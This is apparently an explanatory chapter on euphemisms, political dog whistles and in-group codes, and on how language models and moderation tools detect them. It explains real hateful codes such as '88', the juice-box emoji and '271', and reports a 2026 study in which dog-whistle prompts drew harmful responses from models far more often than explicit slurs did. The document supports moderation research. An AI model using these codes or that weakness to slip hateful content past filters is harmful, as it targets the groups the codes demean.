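An everyday word used as a euphemism for something forbidden tends to appear in sentences where the direct term would also fit. *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* (Zhu, Gong and colleagues, 2021) uses this pattern to find euphemisms that moderators don't know yet. Its examples include "pot", which can mean a container or marijuana, and "heater", which can mean a household appliance or a gun. Banning either word would remove many innocent posts.

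The method needs a large collection of posts and a list of direct terms, such as the names of drugs. It then works in three steps:

1. Collect the sentences that contain a listed term, and replace the term with a blank.
2. Discard sentences that fit almost anything. "I can't find ___ anywhere" could be about keys, whereas "He was arrested for smoking ___" probably isn't. To make this choice, the program asks a language model called BERT to fill the blank, and keeps the sentence if the model's top guesses include a listed term.
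3. Score every word in the model's vocabulary by how well it fits the remaining blanks.

If *h*(*c*, *m*) is the probability that the model gives to word *c* in the blanked sentence *m*, the score is

score(*c*) = the sum of *h*(*c*, *m*) over all the sentences kept.

High-scoring words that aren't already on the list are candidate euphemisms. Before scoring, the researchers train the model further on the posts themselves, so that a word dealers use for a drug gets a higher probability in sentences about drugs than it would from a model of ordinary English.

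A separate procedure identifies what a candidate euphemism refers to. The program blanks out known drug names and trains a classifier to recover them from the rest of the sentence. It then blanks out the euphemism in new sentences and uses the classifier to predict which drug belongs there. The removed names serve as the training labels, so nobody has to label examples by hand.

Zhu, Gong and colleagues reported relative gains in detection accuracy of 30% to 400% over earlier methods. The output is still a ranked list of suspected euphemisms that someone has to check. The original method scored only single words, so it could not have identified "special treatment". Two members of the team extended it to phrases later that year.

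The approach suits drug markets, where many people write many similar sentences about the same goods. It would work much less well on Mugesera's speech, because no single word in "we will send you by the Nyabarongo" stands for killing. "Let's go to work" poses a different problem, because it is a normal sentence with an ordinary meaning, and a program that looks only at that sentence would find no sign of a second meaning.

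*Keyword-Oriented Multimodal Modeling for Euphemism Identification* (2025) describes a system that combines text with images and speech. The system identified euphemisms better than GPT-3.5 and the image-reading model Qwen-VL. It took 0.32 seconds per sentence and cost $0.0004. In one example about drugs, Qwen-VL wrongly interpreted "7" as morphine. A general model may interpret many slang terms correctly but still misread a number that a small group has given its own meaning.

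Other researchers study an easier task, in which the program is told which term to examine. *When Semantic Overlap Is Not Enough* (2026) gave GPT-4o an English or Turkish sentence and a term from it, and asked it to label the term "Euphemistic" or "Literal". In a 2022 competition on similar English sentences, the winning system reached an F1 of 0.88. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o are well behind current models, so their mistakes are a poor guide to what the best systems can do now.

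The instructions to GPT-4o defined euphemisms as indirect expressions that soften harsh, offensive or taboo concepts, such as death, illness, firing, bodily functions and sexual activity. That definition fits "passed away" and "let go" well, but it fits "work" in Butare less well, because the word concealed the killing from outsiders and made it sound like a duty to those taking part. A moderator still could not have learned from the correct answer, "Euphemistic", what the president was asking the crowd to do.

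## Dog whistles

Speakers use dog whistles with mixed audiences, where some listeners would welcome a message that would put others off. A speaker who uses a euphemism, by contrast, usually wants the whole intended audience to understand it. The political term "dog whistle" comes from opinion polling. In 1988 Richard Morin of the *Washington Post* described a "Dog Whistle Effect", in which people answering a survey hear something in a question that the researchers don't. Journalists later used the term mainly for deliberate manipulation by politicians.

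### Four kinds

In his 2003 State of the Union address, George W. Bush said that there was "power, wonder-working power" in the goodness, idealism and faith of Americans. Most listeners heard ordinary rhetoric, but many evangelical Christians recognised the words of a hymn, "There Is Power in the Blood", in which the power is Christ's. Saul calls this an overt dog whistle because the listeners Bush wanted to reach could notice it. The name "overt" is confusing, since most of the audience misses the reference, and *Dogwhistles* (Oxford University Press, 2024) uses the clearer term "overt code dogwhistle".

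A covert dog whistle influences people who don't notice it. The standard example is a television advertisement from the 1988 presidential election, in which George H. W. Bush ran against Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts. The advertisement attacked the state's weekend furloughs for prisoners. Willie Horton, who was serving a life sentence for murder, had fled during a furlough, stabbed a man and raped a woman. The advertisement never mentioned race, but it showed a photograph of Horton, who is Black.

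Speakers can also use either kind without meaning to, which gives four combinations.

| | Intentional | Unintentional |
|---|---|---|
| Overt | Bush says "wonder-working power" | A politician repeats a rival's coded remark without knowing the code |
| Covert | Bush's supporters broadcast the Horton advertisement | News programmes replay it in reports about crime |

Saul's example of an unintentional overt dog whistle starts from another of Bush's remarks. Bush criticised the Dred Scott decision of 1857, in which the Supreme Court held that Black people could not be American citizens. This puzzled many listeners, since hardly anyone defends that decision. But opponents of abortion often compare it to *Roe v. Wade*, and they could take the remark as a sign that Bush agreed with them. Saul imagines a left-wing rival who also condemns the decision, worried that silence might look like support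 for slavery. The rival would then signal opposition to abortion by accident.

The Horton advertisement first ran briefly in a small area, and reporters then showed it to the rest of the country on news programmes. Saul calls such repetitions "amplifier dogwhistles". She doesn't hold the reporters responsible for the original message, but she thinks people should pay attention to the effects of what they repeat.

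### What happens when somebody points it out

For most of the 1988 campaign, journalists treated the advertisement as a story about crime or negative campaigning. Then the civil rights leader Jesse Jackson called it racist. Many commentators ridiculed him, but viewers began to consider whether race was involved. Dukakis, who had lost a large lead in the polls, recovered some ground before losing the election.

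Polls move for many reasons, so this proves little. In *The Race Card* (2001), the political scientist Tali Mendelberg drew better evidence from surveys of voters during the campaign. She measured racial resentment, a set of beliefs that includes the view that Black Americans would be as well off as whites if they tried harder. Exposure to the advertisement made resentful voters more likely to favour Bush, but didn't make people more resentful. The link between resentment and support for Bush weakened after Jackson spoke.

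Mendelberg's explanation is that most white voters had come to reject open racism, although many still held resentful views. A message that brings those views to mind can affect voters without their noticing. Once they realise that race is involved, they can compare their reaction with their principles and correct it.

Barb's implicature succeeds only if Alan recognises that she is turning down the invitation, whereas the Horton advertisement fails if its audience recognises what it is for. Saul therefore classes covert dog whistles as "covert perlocutionary acts". A perlocutionary act is the act of producing an effect by speaking, such as frightening or persuading someone. Saul calls these acts covert because, like deception, they fail if the audience recognises the intended effect.

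If Saul is right, the advertisement makes viewers' existing racial attitudes count for more when they choose a candidate, without communicating a hidden statement. A moderator therefore can't write out what it communicates and check whether it is true, as they could with a presupposed accusation, and can only predict how the advertisement will affect people.

An overt dog whistle can work even when its target audience recognizes the appeal. An evangelical who reads that Bush was appealing to evangelicals learns nothing new. Exposure makes the dog whistle less effective by revealing the appeal to everyone else.

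### The political experiments

Psychologists and political scientists have tested whether coded language has these effects. In *Playing the Race Card in the Post–Willie Horton Era* (2005), Jon Hurwitz and Mark Peffley asked people whether they would rather spend money on antipoverty programmes or on prisons to lock up "violent criminals". For half of the participants, the question said "violent inner city criminals" instead. According to Saul's summary, participants' racial attitudes were unrelated to their answers in the first version. When "inner city" was added, people who held negative stereotypes of Black people became more likely to favour prisons, while those who rejected such stereotypes became less likely to.

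In *Cues That Matter* (2002), Nicholas Valentino, Vincent Hutchings and Ismail White tested versions of a George W. Bush advertisement that used the same words, criticising wasteful government spending, with different pictures. One version had neutral pictures, such as medical files, and others showed Black families receiving help. Racial resentment affected participants' choice of candidate more if they had seen any of these versions than if they had seen a non-political advertisement. The effect disappeared when the pictures contradicted the stereotype, for example by showing a Black family during a line about caring for families.

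Saul concludes that "government spending" has become a racial dog whistle, since even the neutral version had an effect. That conclusion may be too strong, because the comparison group saw nothing about politics. A neutral advertisement about taxes could have strengthened the link just by reminding people of party disagreements.

Bethany Albertson studied the overt kind in *Dog-Whistle Politics* (2015), comparing open religious appeals, coded ones and messages without religion. According to the summary in *Understanding dogwhistles politics* (Torices 2021), both kinds of religious appeal persuaded people who shared the speaker's faith. Outsiders found the open appeals unpersuasive but responded to the coded ones as they did to a message without religion. A politician using a phrase like "wonder-working power" would hope for these responses.

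The evidence on race is less consistent. In Mendelberg's experiments, racial resentment predicted policy views after an implicitly racial message but not after an explicit one. Gregory Huber and John Lapinski repeated the comparison in two experiments with more than 6,300 people, reported in *The "Race Card" Revisited* (2006). Participants tended to reject explicit messages, but implicit messages were no better than explicit ones at making racial resentment influence their opinions. Huber and Lapinski also found that education affected both how easily a message could activate resentment and whether people rejected it, so Mendelberg's two assumptions held for different groups of people.

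In *Who Is Called by the Dog Whistle?* (2019), Rachel Wetts and Robb Willer measured the racial attitudes of white Americans two weeks before showing them a political message. The delay matters because asking about race could itself bring race to mind. In two experiments with 1,797 people in total, one about welfare and one about gun control, implicit messages strengthened the link between racial resentment and policy views, but only among liberals. Wetts and Willer hadn't predicted this pattern, so it needs further testing, but it fits Mendelberg's theory fairly well, since liberals have the most reason to suppress a resentful reaction that they notice.

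Valentino, Fabian Neuner and Matthew Vandenbroek reported four national survey experiments in *The Changing Norms of Racial Political Rhetoric and the End of Racial Priming* (2018). Racial attitudes had a large and stable influence on political opinions whether the racial messages were explicit or implicit. Many participants recognised hostile content but were not upset by it.

These studies reasonably support the claim that coded wording can strengthen the influence of racial attitudes. The claim that this influence disappears when race becomes explicit is much weaker, and whether it holds probably depends on how strongly the audience disapproves of open racism. Saul first thought that an openly racist code would fail with most voters, but added after Donald Trump's election that she was no longer convinced.

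### Rival accounts

The philosopher Jason Stanley argues in *How Propaganda Works* (2015) that dog whistles carry a second, conventional meaning. If news programmes keep pairing the word "welfare" with pictures of Black people in cities, the word comes to convey that Black people are lazy. This second meaning is "not at issue", which means that the speaker adds it to the conversation without offering it for discussion, like "a Spaniard" in "Ravel, a Spaniard".

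The linguists Robert Henderson and Elin McCready object that people can know what "welfare" means without knowing about this association. McCready (2020), in *Dogwhistles, Trust and Ideology*, also points out that conventional content is hard to deny. Somebody who uses an ethnic slur for Germans can't credibly claim to have nothing against Germans, but somebody who says a friend is on welfare can easily deny having anything against welfare. Saul adds the example of a Black speaker who tells a left-wing Black audience that his mother was on welfare while earning the engineering degree that lifted the family out of poverty. This use doesn't seem to convey that Black people are lazy.

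A defender of Stanley could say that the second meaning belongs to a dialect. McCready replies that the group would then use the phrase among themselves, but they have no need for dog whistles when no outsiders are listening. This reply is weak for "wonder-working power", which evangelicals use among themselves in a hymn, but stronger for "inner city". Stanley's account has more trouble with the Horton advertisement, where the racial cue was a photograph and the effect faded after Jackson's criticism. If the message had been part of a conventional meaning, drawing attention to it should not have removed it.

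For the philosopher Justin Khoo, dog whistles need no second meaning because listeners supply the rest from their own beliefs. Torices sets out the pattern in Khoo's *Code Words in Political Discourse* (2017) as follows:

1. The speaker says that *x* is C.
2. The listener already believes that anything that is C is also R.
3. The listener concludes that *x* is R.

A listener who thinks that inner-city neighbourhoods are Black will take a remark about them as a remark about Black neighbourhoods. Similarly, a viewer of the Horton advertisement who already associates Black men with violent crime may conclude that Dukakis's policy is more dangerous than the story of one prisoner suggests.

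But if the inference depends only on what C means, a synonym should work just as well. "Miracle-working power" means much the same as "wonder-working power", but it isn't in the hymn, so it wouldn't work as well. Khoo acknowledges a similar problem with "inner city", since a phrase like "densely populated, high-crime, urban areas" doesn't have the same effect. Torices also objects that if viewers of the Horton advertisement reason from a racist belief that they openly hold, telling them that it is racist should give them no reason to change their minds. Khoo allows the inference to be unconscious, which partly answers this objection.

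Henderson and McCready suggest that the speaker signals a persona, a social identity such as "evangelical Christian". Some dog whistles only signal the persona. Others also enrich the message, because listeners who recognise the persona use it to work out what the speaker means. McCready puts "wonder-working power" in the first group. Saul considers a reading in which Bush was saying that the power of Christ lies in the American people, but some Christians in her audiences told her that this would be heresy. The persona account doesn't depend on whether that reading is right, since evangelicals could recognise one of their own phrases either way.

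The persona account doesn't fit the Horton advertisement well. Viewers didn't need to see its makers as any particular kind of person, and many of those it affected would have disapproved if they had recognised a racist persona. Torices instead proposes that the photograph and the story activated existing attitudes through association. People learn such associations by repeatedly seeing a word or image alongside a stereotype, which also explains why a synonym may have no effect.

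| Account | "Wonder-working power" | The Horton advertisement |
|---|---|---|
| Stanley: a second, conventional meaning | Plausible, if evangelicals share a dialect | Doesn't explain why criticism weakened the effect |
| Khoo: an inference from listeners' beliefs | Doesn't explain why a synonym would fail | Plausible, if the inference is unconscious |
| Henderson and McCready: a persona | Fits well | Viewers didn't need to recognise a persona |
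| Saul and Torices, on covert dog whistles: existing attitudes gain influence | Doesn't apply, since the intended listeners notice the phrase | Fits well |

No account explains both examples well, which suggests that "dog whistle" covers two different things. "Wonder-working power" gives information to people who know the phrase, while the Horton advertisement influences people without their realizing how.

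Saul also considers treating the overt kind as ordinary implicature. A Gricean listener would notice that nobody disputes Dred Scott, find the remark irrelevant and look for a further message. McCready replies that this reverses the two audiences, since listeners who don't know the code find the remark irrelevant, while an opponent of abortion sees its relevance immediately. The objection is good against Saul's version of the reasoning, but implicatures often depend on special knowledge, as the one in the reference letter did.

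### Calculating the persona

Henderson and McCready's account uses the same kind of probability as the model of "some" and "all". If *p* is a persona and *m* is a message, a listener updates by the rule

P(*p* | *m*) ∝ P(*p*) × P(*m* | *p*)

P(*p*) is how likely the listener thought the persona was before hearing the message, and P(*m* | *p*) is how likely a speaker with that persona is to use those words.

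Suppose a listener gives a probability of 0.25 that a politician is evangelical. She knows that an evangelical would use "wonder-working power" in a speech like this with a probability of 0.1, and anyone else with a probability of 0.001. After hearing the phrase, she calculates:

P(evangelical | phrase) = (0.25 × 0.1) / (0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 0.001) = 0.025 / 0.02575 ≈ 0.97

Another listener also starts at 0.25 but has never noticed who uses the phrase. He assumes that everyone uses it with probability 0.001, so his estimate stays at 0.00025 / (0.00025 + 0.00075) = 0.25. With "some" and "all", listeners reached different conclusions because their priors differed. These two listeners have the same prior but reach different conclusions because only one of them knows how evangelicals talk.

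The account also explains why a politician would choose such a phrase. Speakers add up the approval and disapproval they expect from each listener, weighted by how likely that listener is to recognise the persona. As a simplified example, suppose an audience contains 100 evangelicals who know the phrase and 100 secular listeners who don't, and each initially assigns a probability of 0.25 to the speaker being evangelical. A listener who becomes certain that the speaker is evangelical counts as +1 for the speaker if the listener is evangelical and −1 if secular.

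| What the speaker does | Evangelical listeners | Secular listeners | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses an ordinary phrase | +25 | −25 | 0 |
| Says "wonder-working power" | +97 | −25 | +72 |
| Says "I am an evangelical" | +100 | −100 | 0 |
| Says "wonder-working power" after the newspapers have explained it to everyone | +97 | −97 | 0 |

The advantage comes entirely from the difference in knowledge, and it disappears when the secular listeners learn the code.

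An enriching dog whistle conveys an additional meaning to some listeners. In 2014 the Republican congressman Paul Ryan spoke on the radio about a "tailspin of culture, in our inner cities in particular", and about generations of men not working. His colleague Barbara Lee called this a thinly veiled racial attack. Many listeners understood "inner cities" as just a location, but others took it to mean Black neighbourhoods.

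A listener's beliefs about a speaker's persona can change how the listener interprets a phrase. Suppose a listener thinks that speakers with a certain persona mean Black neighbourhoods by "inner cities" 90% of the time, and that other speakers do so 10% of the time. If the listener thinks the probability that the speaker has this persona is 0.25, the probability of the coded reading is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30. If the probability of the persona rises to 0.97, the probability of the coded reading rises to about 0.88.

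### Deniability and false accusations

In 2012, while seeking the Republican presidential nomination, Newt Gingrich called Barack Obama the most successful "food stamp president" in American history. Critics heard an appeal to the stereotype that Black people are lazy. Torices points out that Gingrich could reply that he had nothing against African Americans, and his remark would still make sense as a criticism of Obama's economic policy. The man who joked about his friend not having been to prison had no other purpose he could claim for his remark.

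Openly withdrawing the message would be harder than denying it. If Gingrich had said "I didn't mean to suggest that African Americans are lazy" before anyone had accused him, he would not have contradicted himself, but he would have drawn attention to the stereotype. Torices therefore counts covert dog whistles as deniable but not cancellable. He uses "cancel" more narrowly than Grice did, only for cases where the speaker admits that the audience had good reason to draw the conclusion.

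The philosopher Elisabeth Camp describes overt cases like Bush's remark on Dred Scott as insinuation. The speaker wants listeners to recognise the message but keeps it off the conversational record so that nobody can hold him to it. In *On Deniability* (2023), Alexander Dinges and Julia Zakkou distinguish two kinds of protection. Speakers have deniability if they can make it unreasonable for the audience to conclude that they meant the message, and "untouchability" if they can make it unwise to act on that conclusion. A journalist may be quite sure what a candidate meant and still not challenge him, because viewers who missed the code would side with the candidate. Jackson took that risk in 1988, and people accused him of "playing the race card".

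More evidence about the speaker can remove deniability, but untouchability may remain if a moderator can't explain the decision to people who don't know the code.

People can also hear a dog whistle where the speaker didn't intend one. In 2016 Jill Stein, the Green Party's presidential candidate, criticised regulators "tied to big pharma" while answering a question about vaccines and homeopathy. She said she thought vaccines worked, but people across the internet accused her of opposing them. McCready explains that it is mainly vaccine opponents and supporters of alternative medicine who use the phrase "big pharma". It also has an ordinary meaning, large pharmaceutical companies, and people can distrust those companies and still get vaccinated.

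The persona calculation shows how easily such accusations go wrong. Suppose 1 in 1,000 members of a forum is a white supremacist, and white supremacists are 100 times likelier than other members to use a certain phrase, again with probabilities of 0.1 and 0.001. The probability that a member who uses it is a white supremacist is

(0.001 × 0.1) / (0.001 × 0.1 + 0.999 × 0.001) ≈ 0.09

About ten of every eleven people who used the phrase would be innocent, even though the likelihood ratio is the same 100 to 1 that raised the listener's probability from 0.25 to 0.97. The phrase is therefore good evidence only against a speaker whom other evidence already makes suspicious.

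### From glossaries to language models

*From Dogwhistles to Bullhorns* (Mendelsohn, Le Bras and colleagues, 2023) is the first large computational study of dog whistles. Its glossary has 340 English expressions, mostly from the United States, with more than 1,000 variants. Each entry has an explanation and at least one real example. The glossary covers political phrases like "family values" as well as number and emoji codes from the internet.

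The researchers asked GPT-3, then a leading language model, what 480 of these forms meant. They used 12 prompts for each form, which produced 5,760 answers, and one researcher checked every answer by hand. Some prompts defined "dog whistle", and some included the word "secretly" to hint at a hidden meaning. The table shows how often GPT-3 gave the coded meaning.

| | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
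|---|---|---|
| No definition | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| Definition | 43.7% | 54.3% |

For 80.3% of the dog whistles, GPT-3 gave the right meaning in response to at least one prompt. It therefore had much of the information but often didn't give it unless the question suggested the expression had a hidden meaning. Its answers were right 56.0% of the time for expressions from formal politics and 29.4% of the time for online ones. When asked to list dog whistles, it produced 153 of the glossary's 340 entries, including 69.4% of the formal ones but only 12.9% of the online ones.

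Mendelsohn and colleagues also tested Perspective, Google's widely used tool for scoring toxic language. They filled 237 hateful sentence templates with ordinary group names, slurs or dog whistles, which gave 7,665 sentences. On average, Perspective rated the sentences with dog whistles less toxic than those with group names or slurs.

Perspective estimates the probability that a reader would perceive a text as toxic. Most readers don't perceive a successful dog whistle as toxic, so a low score can be correct by the tool's own standard, even though it doesn't reflect what the text conveys to people who know the code.

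Later models did much better on known dog whistles. In *Silent Signals, Loud Impact*, Kruk, Marchini and colleagues (2024) gave several models 100 sentences, half of which contained a dog whistle. They also recruited 62 crowdworkers, who chose terms and definitions from a list. The table gives F1 scores in per cent, and the models were scored after seeing a few examples.

| Task | Crowdworkers | GPT-4 | Gemini |
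|---|---|---|---|
| Decide whether the sentence contains a dog whistle | 64.8 | 87.4 | 88.3 |
| Identify the dog whistle | 33.6 | 68.2 | 76.0 |
| Define it | 29.7 | 61.9 | 73.5 |

A model could correctly say that a sentence contains a dog whistle but mistake another provocative phrase for it. GPT-4 made a related mistake in a small test by Mendelsohn and colleagues, when it recognised that a message was covertly white supremacist but invented a false explanation of why. A moderator who asked only for "yes" or "no" would miss both mistakes.

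Models do better still when they are given the term to examine. In another test, Kruk and colleagues gave GPT-4 the coded meaning of a term and asked which of about ten sentences used it that way. When they repeated the question and kept only consistent answers, precision reached 96.2%, but the model missed more of the coded uses. They applied this method to 100,000 passages from Reddit and Congress that contained a term from the glossary, and kept 16,550 as confident examples of coded use. This isn't a count of all the coded uses, since the method misses some, but it shows how much a simple search for the terms could overstate coded use.

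The researchers then checked 400 of the confident examples by hand and found that 85.3% were correct. The figure was 89.4% when they included examples with a coded meaning that wasn't in the glossary. In most of the remaining errors, the speaker had used the coded meaning without intending to attack anyone. One came from a 2001 speech in which Congresswoman Cynthia McKinney warned that Muslims feared the campaign against terrorism would become a war on Islam.

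Finding new dog whistles is much harder than recognising old ones. *Making FETCH! Happen* (Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues, 2024) tested programs by giving each one a fifth of the known dog whistles in a collection of posts and having it find the rest. One program, the euphemism detector of Zhu, Gong and colleagues, fills in blanked-out words. One version of it, run on about 300,000 posts from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, had a precision of 0.14%, so a moderator would have had to read about 700 suggestions to find one known dog whistle.

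Sasse and colleagues' own system, EarShot, looks for posts similar in meaning to those that contain a known dog whistle. In one version, a language model then picks out the coded terms. EarShot scored between 2 and 20 points higher than the earlier methods on a measure that gives precision more weight than F1 does. If a program finds a dog whistle that nobody has documented, the test counts it as an error.

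Recognising a dog whistle in a test is also different from responding well to one in conversation. In *Can LLMs Hear the Dogwhistle?*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) put terms from Mendelsohn and colleagues' glossary into 50 templates, such as one asking how the model would join an online discussion of the term, which produced 11,150 prompts. They also filled the same templates with openly offensive terms. Across ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, the dog whistles led to harmful responses about four times as often as the offensive terms did. Requests for humour were the riskiest, and larger models weren't reliably safer.

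Companies have since replaced these models with stronger ones, and the fourfold difference also partly reflects the scoring. A response counted as harmful if it looked harmless but would be harmful under the term's coded meaning, so a model could fail by taking the term in its ordinary sense and cheerfully joining the discussion. A model could avoid such failures by assuming that every term in the glossary was coded, but then it would treat people who used them in their ordinary sense as bigots.

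## Codes understood only within a group

Unlike a dog whistle, which works only if it sounds ordinary to outsiders, an in-group code can be gibberish to them. In *IYKYK* (2025), de Kock, Talat and colleagues quote a forum post that reads, "You should gymcel to looksmaxx and healthmaxx primarily." Any English speaker can see that this needs decoding. The writer is telling other men to exercise, mainly for their looks and their health.

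The post comes from Incels, a misogynistic forum for men who describe themselves as involuntarily celibate. The forum has an extensive in-group code, of the kind researchers call a cryptolect. Mainly members know its special meanings, and other readers usually have to learn them like words in a foreign language. These meanings aren't conversational implicatures. Alan could work out from Barb's answer that she wasn't coming to the party, but reasoning about a speaker's intentions won't tell anyone what an unfamiliar number stands for.

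### How people build codes

| Form | Example | How it works | What else it could be |
|---|---|---|---|
| New word built from shared parts | "Looksmaxx" for improving one's looks | "Looks" plus "maxx", from "maximise" | Hardly anything |
| Ordinary word with a second meaning | "Skype" in place of a slur | Users of a forum agreed on it | The video-call service |
| Number | "88" for "Heil Hitler" | H is the eighth letter of the alphabet | A birth year, or the keys on a piano |
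| Emoji | A juice box for Jews | "Juice" sounds like "Jews" | A drink |
| Sound-alike | "Newspaper eat" for "not tasty" | A pun in Chinese, translated into English | A bad translation |

The juice box is also a sound-alike, so the forms overlap. "Skype" acquired its second meaning in 2016, after Google announced software for detecting abusive comments. Users of the anonymous message board 4chan responded by replacing slurs with the names of technology companies, including Google. A platform could block "looksmaxx" without removing much else, but blocking "Google" would also remove many ordinary comments.

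### Who is supposed not to understand

People use codes for at least three purposes, and codes with different purposes can look the same in writing. One purpose is to keep outsiders from understanding. When sex between men was still a crime in Britain, gay men used a slang called Polari so that they could say "vada the omi" ("look at the man") on a bus without other passengers knowing what they meant.

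Other people use a code to show that they belong. They don't need to confuse outsiders, and the topic may be harmless, like the advice about exercise. Polari served this purpose too, because a man could use a word of it in conversation to see whether a stranger reacted.

The remaining purpose is to avoid moderation. Algospeak, such as "unalive" for "kill" or "die" and "seggs" for "sex", is not meant for a particular group, because its users want every human reader to understand it.

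Coded expressions can keep a meaning secret, signal membership or evade a platform's filter (algospeak), and publishing the meaning affects each use differently. A secret code stops working as soon as the wrong people read the explanation. A sign of membership can survive publication, although it loses its value if outsiders start using it. Algospeak can be common knowledge among humans and still work until the platform updates its filter. A single expression can serve all three purposes. A neo-Nazi who puts "88" in a username greets others who know the number, hides the meaning from neighbours who don't, and gets past a filter that searches for Hitler's name.

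People also need codes when governments persecute or censor them. Chinese internet users have written "May 35th", counting four days past the end of May, to refer to 4 June 1989, when the army crushed the protests around Tiananmen Square. Censors learned the code and blocked it. Software that decodes white supremacists' numbers for moderators could also help censors decode those used by dissidents.

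### "Newspaper eat"

Wan, Li and Huang (2026), in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, studied Chinese-language reviews of American businesses, including restaurants, on Google Maps. Because a bad review can bring social pressure or retaliation, some reviewers code their criticism so that it looks positive or neutral to anyone who relies on a machine translation.

"Not tasty" in Mandarin is *bu hao chi*, which can sound like *bao chi* when said quickly. A reviewer can write *bao chi* with the characters for "newspaper" and "eat", then translate those into English. Some reviewers use emojis for "spicy chicken", *la ji*, to mean "trash", because the two sound almost the same in Chinese. Others split the character for "eat" into its two halves, which readers still recognize as the word but a program processes as two unrelated characters.

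Wan and colleagues count an expression as coded only if the writer deliberately disguised its meaning, so dialect and jargon don't qualify, even if outsiders can't understand them. The two annotators agreed almost perfectly on which reviews contained a code, and their recurring disagreements were mostly about dialect. One phrase that looked coded was a Beijing expression for pulling strings. By this definition, "looksmaxx" isn't coded language if its users aren't trying to disguise its meaning, although it is an in-group code in the wider sense used here.

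Codes of this kind are rare. Wan and colleagues read 5,391 restaurant reviews and found codes in 19 of them (0.35%). To find more, they made a dictionary of known expressions, searched about 118,000 reviews for them, added any new expressions that turned up and searched again. The resulting benchmark has 7,744 reviews, 900 of which contain a code. Because the search started from known expressions, the benchmark probably has few codes that look nothing like them.

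Language models received a definition of coded language and some examples, then identified which reviews they thought contained coded language. DeepSeek-V3.2 had the highest F1, 78%, with a precision of 77% and a recall of 79%. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 92% of the coded reviews but raised more false alarms.

About 12% of the reviews in the benchmark are coded. If DeepSeek-V3.2 made errors at the same rates on ordinary restaurant reviews, where 0.35% are coded, more than nine in ten of the reviews it flagged as coded would not be. It might do better in practice, since many of the benchmark's uncoded reviews were included only because they contained a suspicious phrase.

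### Two extremist forums

De Kock and colleagues tested models on codes that matter more to moderators. They collected all 19.4 million posts publicly available up to November 2024 from Incels and from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum. A statistical method picked out 3,050 candidate words per forum, and sociologists who specialise in these groups read ten posts that used each word. The sociologists accepted a word if seeing somebody use it in a neutral setting would make them think it more likely that the person belonged to the group. They accepted 1,401 words for Incels and 399 for Stormfront.

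That question is about membership, not hatefulness. Similarly, "wonder-working power" was evidence that a politician was evangelical. One expert judged the full list for each forum, so a model's score measures how well it agrees with that expert.

The models had three tasks. The classification task was to label a given word as in-group language or not, and the retrieval task was to find the in-group words in a post. In the definition task, Llama 3.3 defined words, and the experts graded its definitions.

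Llama 3.3 was also the best of seven models at classification, with an F1 of 80.0% for Incels and 64.4% for Stormfront. Fuller instructions, which named the forum and its ideology, raised its scores by about 10 points. Adding example posts made most models identify more of the in-group words but also misclassify more ordinary words as in-group. De Kock and colleagues suggest that the examples made the models more likely to label a word as in-group because the prompt mentioned where the posts came from. They had expected retrieval to be harder than classification, but the results were similar.

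Example posts helped much more with definitions. Given only each word and a general definition of in-group language, Llama 3.3 correctly defined 44.7% of the words from Incels. With full instructions and ten posts, it correctly defined 90.3%. On Stormfront, a single post improved the score a lot, but ten posts added little more, and the highest score was 73.5%.

### Why one forum was easier

Incels members keep reusing the same word parts. Of the 1,401 accepted words, 570 contain "cel", "maxx", "pill" or one of four other parts, which a model can use to identify the whole word as forum vocabulary. Without those 570 words, the best F1 for Incels falls to 71.0%, which removes more than half of the gap between the forums. The test itself may explain some of the remaining gap. Only 13% of the Stormfront candidates were in-group words, compared with 46% for Incels, so mistakes on ordinary words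 reduce precision more for Stormfront.

A familiar part makes a word easier to recognise but not always easier to define. For example, the models sometimes wrongly traced "-cel" to "excel". Filtering by suffix is also crude, because a rule against every word ending in "-cel" would block "cancel" and "parcel". But other researchers have counted more than 1,500 different words with this suffix, too many to list by hand.

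Stormfront's vocabulary relies more on acronyms and symbols, and the surrounding sentence rarely reveals what an acronym stands for. In one post, a member looking for a Ku Klux Klan group signs off with "KLASP", which stands for "Klannish Loyalty, a Sacred Principle". Llama 3.3 correctly explained the greeting at the start of the post but expanded "KLASP" as "Keep Loyalty And Safety Paramount". De Kock and colleagues think Stormfront members are more concerned with hiding their meaning, while Incels members are more concerned with showing that they belong.

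A language model that misinterprets a group's coded term can miss serious content. Llama 3.3 took a post about people "roping" to be about people forming romantic relationships, but on the Incels forum the word refers to suicide. Example posts can also mislead a model. "Apache" is a transphobic meme on these forums, but the ten posts containing the word that the model was given were all about real helicopters.

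These models date from 2024, and newer ones probably recognize more of the vocabulary. But developers often remove toxic text from training data so that their models won't reproduce it, which also removes examples that would help the models recognize it. When de Kock and colleagues trained a smaller model further on the forum posts, it got better at detecting radical content, including, in some tests, posts from an unrelated ideology. They therefore propose using separate models to write text and to monitor it.

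### Coded posts on TikTok

In February 2026 a local AfD politician in Germany posted an Instagram video about elites who supposedly drink children's blood. The text in the video included the question of whether "an Austrian painter" had been right about them, and a juice box emoji accompanied the word for elites. Readers who know the code will recognise references to Hitler, Jews and an old antisemitic accusation. After a national outcry, the politician said she hadn't recognised any of these references and hadn't even known that Hitler painted, which nothing in the video can disprove.

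Wyn Brodersen and Maik Fielitz use this case to introduce *Hate in Small Portions* (2026), their VOX-Pol study of TikTok. They collected 20,965 German and English posts from January 2025 to February 2026 by searching for 34 hashtags, and kept only posts with more than 500 views. They classified a weighted random sample of 2,446 by hand. About 3% were unambiguously antisemitic, and another 19% used puns, numbers or allusions that allowed an antisemitic interpretation without stating it.

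Some posts use the number 271 to suggest, falsely, that 271,000 Jews died in the Holocaust instead of about six million. The number comes from a historical document that counts death certificates from some of the concentration camps. One post shows it on a joke road sign, next to the distances to Auschwitz and to Agartha, a mythical Aryan civilisation inside a hollow earth. A moderator who looked at each item separately would see two place names and a number, and might miss the claim about the Holocaust.

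Half of the unambiguous posts had fewer than about 1,800 views, and a quarter had more than about 16,500. A quarter of the ambiguous posts had more than 27,000 views, and a few had millions. Brodersen and Fielitz argue that ambiguity helps antisemitism spread, because people share a joke or a trend without accepting the ideology behind it.

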